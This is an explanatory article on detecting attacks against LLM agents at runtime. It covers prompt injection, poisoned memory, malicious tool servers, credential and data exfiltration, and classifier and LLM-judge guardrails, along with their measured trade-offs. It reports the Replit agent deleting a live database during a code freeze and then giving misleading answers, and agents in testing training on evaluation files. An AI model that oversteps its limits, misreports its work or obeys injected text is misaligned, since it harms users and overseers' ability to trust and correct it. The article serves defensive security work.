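# Runtime threat detection in AI applications, from model input to real-world effect

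## What happens when an AI application runs, and what it means to watch it

Runtime threat detection in AI applications is the practice of recognising attacks on software that uses a language model while that software is running. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. On its own it can do little else, but developers now routinely connect models to email accounts, file systems, databases and cloud services, where their output can delete a file or pay an invoice. Anyone who can influence that output can affect what the application does. Security teams therefore record what the application takes in, what it does and what changes as a result, and search those records for signs of an attack.

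### One harmless request

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant to change the delivery address on order 4471 to the firm's Leeds office. The assistant consists of a model and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) explains that the harness controls what text reaches the model, which tools are available and whether the work continues.

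The harness first assembles the input from the developers' standing instructions, a list of tools and the employee's message. The list gives each tool's name, its description and the arguments it takes. The assistant has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that changes an order's address. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would class the first as a retrieval tool, which collects information, and the second as an execution tool, which alters something outside the agent.

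The model cannot look anything up itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says that the model only emits a structured request, called a tool call, and other software carries it out. Here the tool call contains the name of the look-up tool, the order number, and a unique identifier. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the identifier is used later to match the call with its result.

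The harness reads the call, checks that the assistant may make it, and passes it on. The tool may run in a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents, often over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool server queries the order database and returns the items, the current address, and a free-text note that the customer left. The harness then sends the model a new request containing everything from the first one plus the tool call and its result. This time the model returns a call to the address tool, with the Leeds address as an argument. The harness runs it, and the tool server updates the record for order 4471 in the database. The harness sends a confirmation back to the model, which returns a sentence for the employee and no further tool call, so the loop ends.

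The job took three model calls and two tool calls. An agent is an application like this one, in which a model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task is done. Its execution path is the whole chain from the employee's message to the altered database record, and a trace is the time-ordered record of one run along that chain. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) formally defines a trace as a sequence of calls (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), each pairing a tool name with a set of named arguments, followed by a final response in ordinary language. For security work, the trace also needs the tool results, because outside text comes in through them. The final response is the weakest evidence of what happened, because a model can write that it has changed the address whether or not the change went through. Only the tool result or the database can show whether it did.

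### Why the next run may differ

Conventional software mostly follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Kim and colleagues point out that in an agent, the model can choose the steps as it goes, depending on the task and what it has read. On another run, the same assistant might ask the employee to confirm the address first, or look up the order twice.

Some of this variation is deliberate. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word fragment), and the surrounding software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

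Identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at that setting and received 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The answers differed because computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. On a typical server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together, so other customers' traffic can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the company fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds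 instead of 26 in one test.

In an agent, a different word early on can lead to a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. Yagubyan tested which parts of a run stay consistent by running six models on 19 office-style tasks, ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases. Vague requests produced the least consistent behaviour. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and the tools were simulated, so the consistency ranking of tool order, arguments and final text is probably more durable than the numbers.

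Newer systems still vary a lot from run to run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings and scored each delivered program from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095.

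A detector therefore has to treat normal behaviour as a range. Yagubyan suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run, since 60% of divergences begin there. That is a sensible, lightweight check on reliability, but it would be a weak defence against attack, because an instruction hidden in the fifth document an agent opens takes effect after the check is over.

### Instructions and data in one stream

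In the address example, the input to the second model call contains the developers' instructions, the employee's request and the customer's note. The harness can keep track of where each piece came from, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. The program sends the command and the data to the database engine separately, so the engine treats a malicious entry in a name field only as a name. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can label the customer's note as data, and model makers can train a model to give the developers' text priority.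 Both measures make the model less likely to act on an instruction in the note, an attack known as prompt injection, but neither can guarantee that it won't.

David C draws a comparison with a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C also suggests, as a forecast, that the problem may never be solved. Either way, the practical advice for systems now in use is to limit what the agent can do and to log enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The logs might include the model's full input and output along with its tool use.

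### Detection beside testing and permissions

Testing before release runs the assistant through known attacks and awkward cases. This catches many problems, but it covers only a sample of what the agent might do. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation, even though nobody had attacked the agents and their settings were fixed. At that rate, about 3%, a tester who tried three runs would see no violations roughly nine times in ten. Testers also can't try text that attackers haven't written yet.

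Permissions settle in advance what the assistant may do. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds a harness around this idea, in which the model's tool call is a proposal and the host program decides whether to execute it. A rule could keep the assistant out of the payroll table, or require a person to confirm every change of address. But if the assistant may change addresses freely, an ordinary permission rule treats the employee's change and one prompted by a stranger's note alike, because both are the same allowed call from the same account. Runtime detection assesses whether this particular change, coming after this note, looks like an attack. That judgement will sometimes be wrong, which is a good reason to keep the permissions as well.

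"Monitoring" often covers several different activities. Observing means keeping the record. Alerting means notifying someone when part of the record looks suspicious. Blocking means stopping a call before the harness runs it, so the check has to finish while the call waits. A guardrail is a check that can block text or a proposed action. Responding means acting afterwards, such as by suspending the agent, withdrawing its credentials or restoring the old address. A system that only alerts can detect an attack and still let the parcel go to the wrong place. An early alert can still be useful, because David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

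### Older relatives

The idea of finding attacks in a system's own records goes back at least to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study of a customer's mainframes. Those machines kept audit records largely for billing, and the study proposed using them to establish what was normal for each user and then look for departures. Odd hours or unusual volumes of data might reveal someone using a stolen password. An employee who misused genuine access would be harder to find, and small abuses would escape altogether. An agent that follows a hidden instruction resembles that employee, since its credentials are real and each of its actions may be allowed. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1986) became the founding paper of the field, according to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis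 and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) called auditing the last line of defence, arguing that no technology can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, applied monitoring to individual programs. They showed that short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, could separate normal from abnormal behaviour in several common Unix programs.

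Commercial tools later brought this kind of recording to ordinary office computers and servers. Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, named the category "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response", which the industry soon shortened to EDR. EDR tools look for suspicious activity on a machine and help staff investigate it. Runtime application self-protection, or RASP, monitors from inside the application. In the US government's wording, available through myctrl.tools' *SI-7(17) Runtime Application Self-Protection*, it uses information from the running software to detect and block the exploitation of vulnerabilities, whereas a firewall has only network information. RASP fits AI applications imperfectly. If a customer's note leads the assistant to change an address, the harness, the tool server and the database may all have worked as their programmers intended, with no software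 flaw for RASP to catch.

### Four places to take records

The address change leaves traces in more than one place. A recorder at the model can keep the full text that goes in and comes out, including the customer's note. A recorder in the harness can keep the tool calls with their arguments, results and order. The harness record has a gap for tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers. With Anthropic's web search, for example, the application usually receives details of a search only after it has run.

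The operating system provides data that does not depend on the harness's own records. This data can show which process started, which files it opened and which machines it contacted. Many tools now collect it through eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the system's kernel. If the company rents its database from a cloud provider, the cloud account's logs can also show which identity changed which resource, provided the company has switched on the right kind of logging.

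Anderson's firm already favoured independent records for each major component, because an intruder who has to pass several recording points must subvert all of them to stay hidden. The study also acknowledged that separate records make more work for whoever has to read them. The same is true of AI applications. The harness records the address change under a tool-call identifier, the operating system under a process number, and the cloud account under the name of a service identity. Correlation means establishing that all of these records belong to the same event.

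### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 200 runs of the assistant, 20 of which contain an attack. It flags 16 of those 20 and 9 of the 180 harmless runs.

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. Recall tells us little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every run has a recall of 100%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 16 out of 25, or 64%. The same detector would have much lower precision if attacks were rarer.

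## The attacks that runtime monitoring looks for

Most names for attacks on AI applications come from two public catalogues. One is from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community of security specialists known for its "top ten" lists of software risks. In December 2025 it released a list for agents, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, according to OWASP (2025). The American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains the other, *ATLAS* (2020), a database of attackers' techniques against AI systems. In the July 2026 version, each technique is labelled "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Roughly, these mean that it has worked in research, that it has worked against a realistic system, or that a real attacker has used it.

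Both catalogues cover more than one part of the execution path, and many attacks start in one part and do harm in another. For detection, it is useful to know where each class of attack leaves its first trace, where it does harm, and which records could connect the two.

### Attacks that arrive as text

In prompt injection, an attacker's text steers the model. The attack is direct when the attacker types that text into the application, so the first trace is the user's message. It is indirect when the text arrives in other content the model reads, such as the customer's note on order 4471, and the first trace is then the tool result that carried the note.

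*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on such attacks, published up to October 2025. In 30 of them, the attack aimed to change what the system did. Only four papers covered attacks on confidential data, and two covered attempts to make the system unavailable. In 27, the attack text was disguised or invisible to a person, so an employee who opened the same document as the agent might notice nothing. A log that keeps only what a person would see on the page could miss the first trace of the attack.

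The harm from an injection usually appears later, in a tool call. If the customer's note leads the assistant to send someone else's parcel to a stranger, the damage is the changed address in the orders database. The harness's trace records both the note and the address change, in sequence. If the new address appears in the note and nowhere in the employee's request, that is strong evidence that the note caused the change, though the sequence alone wouldn't prove it. Text classifiers, which score passages for signs of injection, check the note but not the address change.

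Some hostile text contains no instructions. Kim and colleagues treat false data as a separate type of attack and give the example of an attacker who supplies the value for a sensitive financial parameter. If someone alters a supplier's bank details in a document and an agent copies them into a payment, the agent has done what its user asked, and there is no planted command to find. Only comparing the details with an independent record would expose the fraud.

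An attacker may also want influence that outlasts a single run. Many agents keep notes between runs. Many also search company documents and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A planted note or document can sit unread for weeks before it affects an agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, January 2026), a presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that still shaped its answers weeks later. An attack can also affect people other than the user it first reached. MITRE points out that when several people share one chat with an agent, a single malicious message can change how the agent treats the others.

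This complicates detection because a trace covers only one run. The trace of the harmful run shows the agent reading its own memory, which agents do all the time. To work back to the attacker, an investigator needs a record of what wrote each memory entry and when. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update and keeping earlier versions known to be good. For documents, the investigator needs the store's edit history and a record in the trace of which passages the agent retrieved.

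### Malicious add-ons and tool servers

An attacker can supply the tool itself instead of planting text for a tool to find. The goal is lasting access to other people's agents, and it matters which part of the tool is malicious.

A malicious tool's description can change how the model uses a different, trustworthy tool, even if the model never calls the malicious one, because the model reads the description of every connected tool. The first trace of the attack is then in the tool list at the start of the run, and the harm may appear under the trustworthy tool's name.

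A tool may also have an accurate description but malicious code. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the requested message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The model's request and the result it gets back are both normal, so the model's and the harness's records show nothing suspicious. The evidence is in the tool server's network connections or the mail provider's log. An investigator could compare those with the arguments in the harness's trace and find a recipient nobody requested.

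A malicious tool can also return results that contain instructions. In the model's input, these look just like indirect injection, but the remedy differs. A malicious tool has to be removed, whereas in indirect injection a sound tool has fetched a page that contains the instructions.

Attackers can publish a harmless tool, wait for people to adopt it, and then release a malicious update. Approving tools at installation doesn't help much against this. A harness that records each tool's version and description at every run would at least show that a tool had changed shortly before the trouble began.

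People who run agents on their own computers are particularly exposed. Programs such as OpenClaw act with all the privileges of the person who starts them, and users extend them with "skills", packages of instructions and code from public marketplaces. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a June 2026 audit of such programs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, cites one earlier study that counted over 300 malicious skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, and another that found hundreds more that leak credentials through the text given to the model. These counts don't measure how many people installed the skills.

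The audit examined the agents' own code. It drew on 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw alone, using 229 to write its detection rules and 217 to test them. Zhang and colleagues describe one weakness in which a loader runs a skill's setup code before the permission check. A hostile skill could therefore do damage before the model made any tool calls. A trace of tool calls would contain no record of this, so the operating system's records would be the first place to look.

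### Permitted tools, credentials and data

An attacker who can steer the agent often doesn't need a malicious tool, because the permitted tools are enough. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to clear out old items. A crafted input leads the agent to treat current records as old and delete them. Every call is within the rules. The first sign of misuse is in the arguments of the tool call, and the harm is in the database. The call's identifier and the database log can show that the call caused the deletion, but someone has to compare the deletion with what the user asked for to see that it was wrong.

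Researchers have studied attacks involving an AI application's actions much less than those involving its input. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) classified 85 papers by the main weakness each addressed. About 66% dealt with input, such as prompt injection, and only four papers (4.7%) dealt with actions, such as tool misuse. Four is very few, though the gap probably overstates the neglect, since a paper counted under input may also cover an injection that leads to tool misuse.

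Credential thieves want a password or key that works without the agent. MITRE lists several places where they can find one through an agent, including documents it can search, mailboxes and code repositories it can open, and its own configuration files, where developers often leave keys for convenience. The first trace is a file read, or a tool result that contains a secret. The harm may come days later, when someone uses the key in a cloud account from a different machine, without the agent. The cloud log identifies the key, but tracing the theft also requires a record of which agent run accessed it. That record can store an identifier for the key instead of the key itself.

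Sometimes an agent has more authority than it should even though nobody has stolen anything. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a programming assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and accidentally passes it to a lesser agent during a handover. An attacker then asks the lesser agent to make a private repository public. GitHub's log shows a valid change made with a valid token. Only the harness's record of the handover shows how the lesser agent got the token.

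Taking data out of a company usually requires two steps that both look ordinary. The agent reads something confidential, then sends an email, edits a shared document or updates a customer record, with the confidential material in the arguments of that second call. The harm occurs outside the company, beyond its records. Detecting the theft requires comparing the read with the send and checking the mail or network log to see where the message went. MITRE labels this technique "realized" and indirect prompt injection only "demonstrated".

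### Hostile code and stolen model access

Many agents can run commands, and an attacker who gets one to run the wrong command gains access to whatever that agent's account can reach. Sotiropoulos recounts a case in which Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, read a web page and ran an attacker's commands inside a container, an isolated environment meant to limit damage. The commands then escaped the container and reached the host machine. The first trace of such an attack is a tool call or a new process, and the harm falls on the machine and anything it connects to. When an agent downloads and runs a script, the harness may record only the script's name, while the operating system records each process the script starts. The chain of parent and child processes links those records to the harness.

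The last class of attack can bypass the victim's application. Companies pay model providers by usage and identify themselves with a key, so someone who steals the key can run models at the owner's expense. The harness's traces look normal because the thief isn't using the harness. The first sign is in the provider's usage log, perhaps as requests from an unfamiliar address or for a model the company never uses, and the harm shows up in the bill. The key's identifier can link the requests and the charges to the run or leak that exposed the key.

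MITRE separates hijacking a victim's computing resources from "cost harvesting", in which the attacker only wants the victim to lose money. In one form of cost harvesting that passes through the harness, planted text leads the agent into pointless searches or endless loops, and the trace shows far more calls than the task needed. MITRE lists this form only as "feasible".

### How OWASP and MITRE sort the attacks

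Most of these classes have a counterpart in both catalogues, but the fit is loose in several places.

| Attack class | First trace | Where the harm appears | OWASP's agentic list | MITRE's ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | User's message or tool result | A later tool call | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Poisoned memory or documents | Memory write or document edit | A later run, perhaps another user's | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning; AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
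| Malicious add-ons and tool servers | Tool list, or the tool server's connections | Anything the agent can reach | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
| Misuse of permitted tools | Arguments of a tool call | Database, files or accounts | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Theft of credentials | File read or tool result | Another system, often later | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Several entries, by where the credential was |
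| Removal of data | Arguments of an outgoing call | Outside the company | No entry of its own | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Running of hostile code | Tool call or new process | The machine and its connections | Unexpected Code Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| Model use at the victim's expense | Provider's usage log | The bill | No entry of its own | Application Access Token; Cost Harvesting if the aim is to cause loss |

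OWASP's list is organized by risk to the application. It has no entry for stolen data because that can result from a hijacked goal, a misused tool or several other failures. It also has no entry for excessive use of models, although OWASP's separate 2025 list for language models includes it as "Unbounded Consumption". MITRE instead lists attackers' actions, which it calls techniques, under 16 aims such as gaining entry, stealing credentials or causing damage. It therefore describes one incident as a chain of several techniques. This helps people who write detection rules, because a technique is often close to an event that a recorder can capture.

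The OWASP and MITRE schemes also draw some boundaries differently. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists an exploit involving GitHub's tool server under supply-chain vulnerabilities. According to Sotiropoulos, an attacker got the tool to return text that the agent took as guidance. MITRE limits tool poisoning to cases where the tool itself is malicious or compromised, and excludes hostile data fetched by a sound tool. If GitHub's tool was sound, MITRE would class the case as poisoned data leading to indirect injection. A company that counts its alerts under both schemes could therefore report a supply-chain problem under one and none under the other.

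OWASP's four remaining entries have no row of their own in the table. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication covers forged or altered messages between agents. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers agents that persuade people to approve something harmful. For example, an assistant might wrongly assure a finance clerk that a supplier's payment has passed its checks, and the payment record would then show a genuine approval from an employee. Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents both include cases where harm occurs without an attacker, and MITRE has no obvious category for such cases.

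MITRE includes a lot of attacker activity that happens outside the application. An attacker might poison a model's training data, rehearse on a private copy of the model, or use AI to fake a voice on the phone. None of this leaves a trace on the victim's execution path while it is happening.

### Two incidents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues reasonably describe their list as reflecting real experience rather than theoretical risk, but they use "incident" for both flaws that researchers demonstrated and attacks that hurt someone. EchoLeak, their main example of a hijacked goal, was a demonstrated flaw. An outsider's email could cause Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak internal data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and told Microsoft, which had fixed it by the time the details came out in June 2025. Microsoft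 said that no customers had been affected.

The second case did reach users. The tool server postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a new version was also sending a copy of every message to an outside address. Koi's automated scans of published software had detected the change in behaviour between versions. MITRE, which cites Koi's report, warns that installed copies of such a tool can keep causing harm after a marketplace removes it. In both cases, the problem was found by outsiders studying the product, not by a victim monitoring its own agents.

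### When nobody attacked the agent

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database (one in live use), although no outsider had planted instructions for it to follow. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* notes that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The user, an investor named Jason Lemkin who was building an application with the agent, discovered the loss and made it public. Sotiropoulos says the agent had invented a maintenance task for itself and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

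Now suppose a stranger's hidden instruction had caused the same deletion. The tool call would have the same name and could have the same arguments. The agent would use the same credentials, the operating system would record the same process, and the database would log the same command from the same account. These records wouldn't show what happened inside the model to cause the deletion. The agent's own explanation wouldn't settle the matter either, since a model can give a false account of a mistake as easily as of an attack.

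The best place to look for a difference is earlier in the trace. If hostile text arrived just before the agent deleted the database, and the deletion matches the text's instructions, an attack is likely. But agents read outside text constantly, so its presence alone proves little. A trace that looks clean doesn't rule out an attack either, because the cause may be a memory entry from three weeks ago or a tool server with hostile code. An investigator can rerun the task without the suspicious text and see whether the agent still deletes the database. Because runs vary so much on their own, a single rerun would be weak evidence, and it might take dozens to distinguish the text's effect from chance.

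When several agents work together, the trail from cause to effect gets longer. In one of Sotiropoulos's scenarios, a security agent wrongly reports that harmless network traffic is a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the report and start shutting down parts of the company's network. The false report might come from an alert injected by an attacker or from the first agent's own mistake. The other agents receive the same message and take the same steps in either case, so their traces don't show which it was.

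OWASP's Rogue Agents entry covers both compromised agents and agents that drift from their purpose on their own. MITRE's entry for data destruction through an agent's tools describes an adversary who invokes the tool, so a security team that labels every alert with a MITRE technique would have to leave the Replit deletion unlabelled or imply an attacker who didn't exist. A detection rule that flags bulk deletions in a live database can catch them whether or not an attacker is involved, while a rule that searches for planted instructions can catch only the attack.

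## Checking the text that enters and leaves the model

A planted instruction can steer a model only after reaching it as text, so many defences inspect that text. Before passing a document to the model, the harness can run it through a separate program that estimates whether the text is part of an attack. It can check the model's answer the same way before anyone acts on it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls this kind of detector the easiest defence to deploy because it requires no change to the agent or the model.

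### From a passage to a decision

The address change on order 4471 involves at least three passages worth checking: the employee's message, the tool result with the customer's note, and the model's closing sentence. An assistant with a document store or a memory would add retrieved passages and old notes. Products differ in how many of these they cover. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe *LlamaFirewall*, an open-source set of guardrails that their employer, Meta, uses in production. It can scan messages in five roles, which Meta lists as user, system, tool, assistant and memory. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter checks the user's message for attacks by the user, and checks documents and tool results for hidden instructions.

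AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a narrower filter in Amazon's cloud service. When an application calls a model directly, the filter checks only the text that the developer has tagged as user input, because the developer's standing instructions look a lot like an attempt to give the model new ones. If the developer tags nothing, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all. A customer's note that the harness adds outside the tags would also reach the model unchecked.

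Many checks use a trained classifier, a small model that sorts text into classes instead of continuing it. LlamaFirewall uses Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version has 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports that the developers trained it on known attacks, harmless web text and ordinary requests. It accepts 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so the harness has to split a longer document and check each segment. Liu's tests scored each document by its highest-scoring segment.

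The score runs from 0 to 1. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. Meta counts text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. A note that politely asks for delivery to a different address doesn't override any instructions, so the classifier may not be meant to catch it.

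The check flags the text when its score s is at least a threshold t. Amazon Bedrock customers choose a filter strength instead of a numeric threshold. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, low strength blocks only text that the filter classes as harmful with high confidence, medium strength also blocks medium-confidence cases, and high strength blocks low-confidence cases as well.

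The application must then handle the result. LlamaFirewall can return "allow", "block" or a request for human review. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a travel-planning agent that opens a review page containing a hidden instruction. If Prompt Guard flags the page, the harness drops the page before the model processes it. Amazon's filter can replace blocked text with a set message or only report the detection. Report-only mode lets a team see what the filter would have blocked before allowing it to interrupt anyone's work.

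Checks on the model's output work in much the same way as checks on its input, but look for problems such as prohibited content, leaked secrets or unsafe code. They can also catch the results of an attack that the input check missed. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce what its makers trained it to refuse. With ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, the system detected 93.1% of jailbreaks from the input alone and 93.9% with the output check added. The gain was small because the input check had missed few attacks, so an output check would add more behind a weaker input filter.

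### What moving the threshold costs

Liu's experiments illustrate the trade-off between missing attacks and blocking harmless text. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, then planted instructions in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. Liu labeled any result that changed as hostile. One test set contained 585 harmless tool results and 432 hostile ones.

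PIGuard, an open detector, caught about three-quarters of the hostile results at its default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. A team that finds this intolerable could raise the threshold until only 1% of harmless results are blocked. The table compares PIGuard at both settings with Prompt Guard 2 at the 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector and setting | Harmless results flagged, of 585 | Hostile results caught, of 432 | Hostile results missed |
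|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, default threshold | 117 | about 320 | about 112 |
| PIGuard, 1% false alarms | about 6 | about 9 | about 423 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), 1% false alarms | about 6 | about 300 | about 132 |

The team avoids about 111 false alarms by raising PIGuard's threshold, but misses about 311 more attacks. It misses so many because PIGuard gives some harmless results very high scores. For example, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. A threshold high enough to let such messages through is also above the scores of nearly all the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 separates harmless results from attacks much better on this material, so it can keep a low false-alarm rate without missing as many attacks.

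Even a 1% false-alarm rate can disrupt an agent's work, because an agent can take in many tool results during one task. If each harmless result had an independent 1% chance of being blocked, a task with 20 harmless results would have a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of losing at least one. The AgentDojo tasks average only three or four results each, but a detector that flagged 30.1% of harmless results would still have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. Harmless text also far outnumbers hostile text in most applications, which lowers precision, the share of flagged text that is actually hostile.

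Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, distinguish ranking from deciding. A detector can usually score attacks above harmless text and still be of little use at a strict threshold. For example, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, a study from the online marketplace eBay, asked GPT-5.5, a large language model, to estimate the probability that a text was an attack. The model scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text about 90% of the time, but it caught only 8.4% of attacks when false alarms were held to 1%.

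### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest check searches the text for a list of patterns, usually written as regular expressions. Each rule takes almost no time to run, and a developer can see exactly why it matched, but it misses attacks worded differently from its pattern. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) compared 75 such rules with the smaller, 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2. The rules caught 14.1% of attacks with a precision of 99.2%, in under a millisecond. Prompt Guard caught 44.4% with a precision of 88.7%, taking 49 milliseconds on average.

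Both sets of figures supposedly come from the same 524 cases, but the rules' figures don't fit that set. Prompt Guard's figures imply that 248 of the cases are attacks. Catching 14.1% of those would produce about 35 correct alerts, too few for a precision of 99.2% to be possible. The rules' figures may come from a larger set. The general pattern is still plausible, since narrow rules should have few false alarms and many misses.

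Rules that stop attacks can also keep an agent from finishing its user's task. In a test on AgentDojo, *CT0* (2026) used a fixed set of rules against two known kinds of attack, and the rules stopped all 64 attempts. But the agent completed its user's task in only 18 of those runs, compared with 42 when it had no guard. A model-based guard did better overall. It reduced successful attacks from 16 to two, and in a separate set of 32 runs without attacks, the agent finished 22 tasks, one fewer than with no guard. Judging a guard requires both measures, because an agent that does nothing is safe from attacks but completes no tasks.

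A language model can also act as a judge. The harness sends it the passage and a question, such as whether the passage tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. Unlike most classifiers, the judge can take the user's request into account. In Liu's tests on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (a simulation of customer service), two small judges caught between 54% and 78% of planted instructions at a 1% false-alarm rate. They did roughly as well as Prompt Guard 2 but worse than the best specialised classifier, Horizon-Labs, which caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and every attack on τ-bench.

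A judge's results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tried four wordings with the same judge on about 10,000 harmless texts and indirect injections. Recall ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false-alarm rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false-alarm rate. Rewording the question had much the same effect as moving a threshold, except that nobody could predict the size of the change.

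Larger judge models can catch more attacks, but they are slow. On Lan and colleagues' set of 47,611 texts, GPT-5.5 as a judge missed 17.1% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5, while the classifier Prompt Guard 2 missed 93.2%. Their false-alarm rates were closer, at 13.0% and 10.0%. GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds per text on average, including network time, and Prompt Guard 2 took 44 milliseconds. Three checks in a row would therefore add nearly 12 seconds to the address change with GPT-5.5 and about 0.13 seconds with Prompt Guard 2.

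Lan and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the classifier handles clear cases and sends doubtful ones to the judge, but it saved very little. To bring missed attacks down to 1%, they had to send over 91% of all texts to the judge, and the combined system still blocked at least 40% of the harmless ones. This was partly because they had deliberately set the judge to miss as little as possible. The classifier also gave the attacks it missed an average score of 0.011, so they looked clearly harmless rather than doubtful.

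### Why the same filter gets such different results

Meta reports far better results for Prompt Guard 2 than Lan and colleagues do. The table shows the larger version's recall in five tests, each with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Test material | Source | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Private set of English jailbreaks | Meta | 97.5% |
| AgentDojo tool results | Liu | 69.4% |
| τ-bench tool results | Liu | 57.9% |
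| BIPIA: instructions planted in emails, tables and code answers | Liu | 10.4% |
| Mixture of four benchmarks | Lan and colleagues | 1.2% |

Meta tested Prompt Guard on datasets it hadn't used in training, but the attacks were direct jailbreaks, which Prompt Guard is designed to recognise. Many BIPIA attacks ask the model to do an unrelated and harmless job, and Liu found that almost every detector missed most of those. BIPIA also supplied about three-quarters of Lan and colleagues' mixture, and some of the mixture's harmless texts were chosen because they resemble attacks, which forces the threshold up. Lan and colleagues caution that the mixture, in which 88% of texts are attacks, doesn't represent live traffic. These tests therefore don't establish that Prompt Guard catches either 1% or 97% of real attacks.

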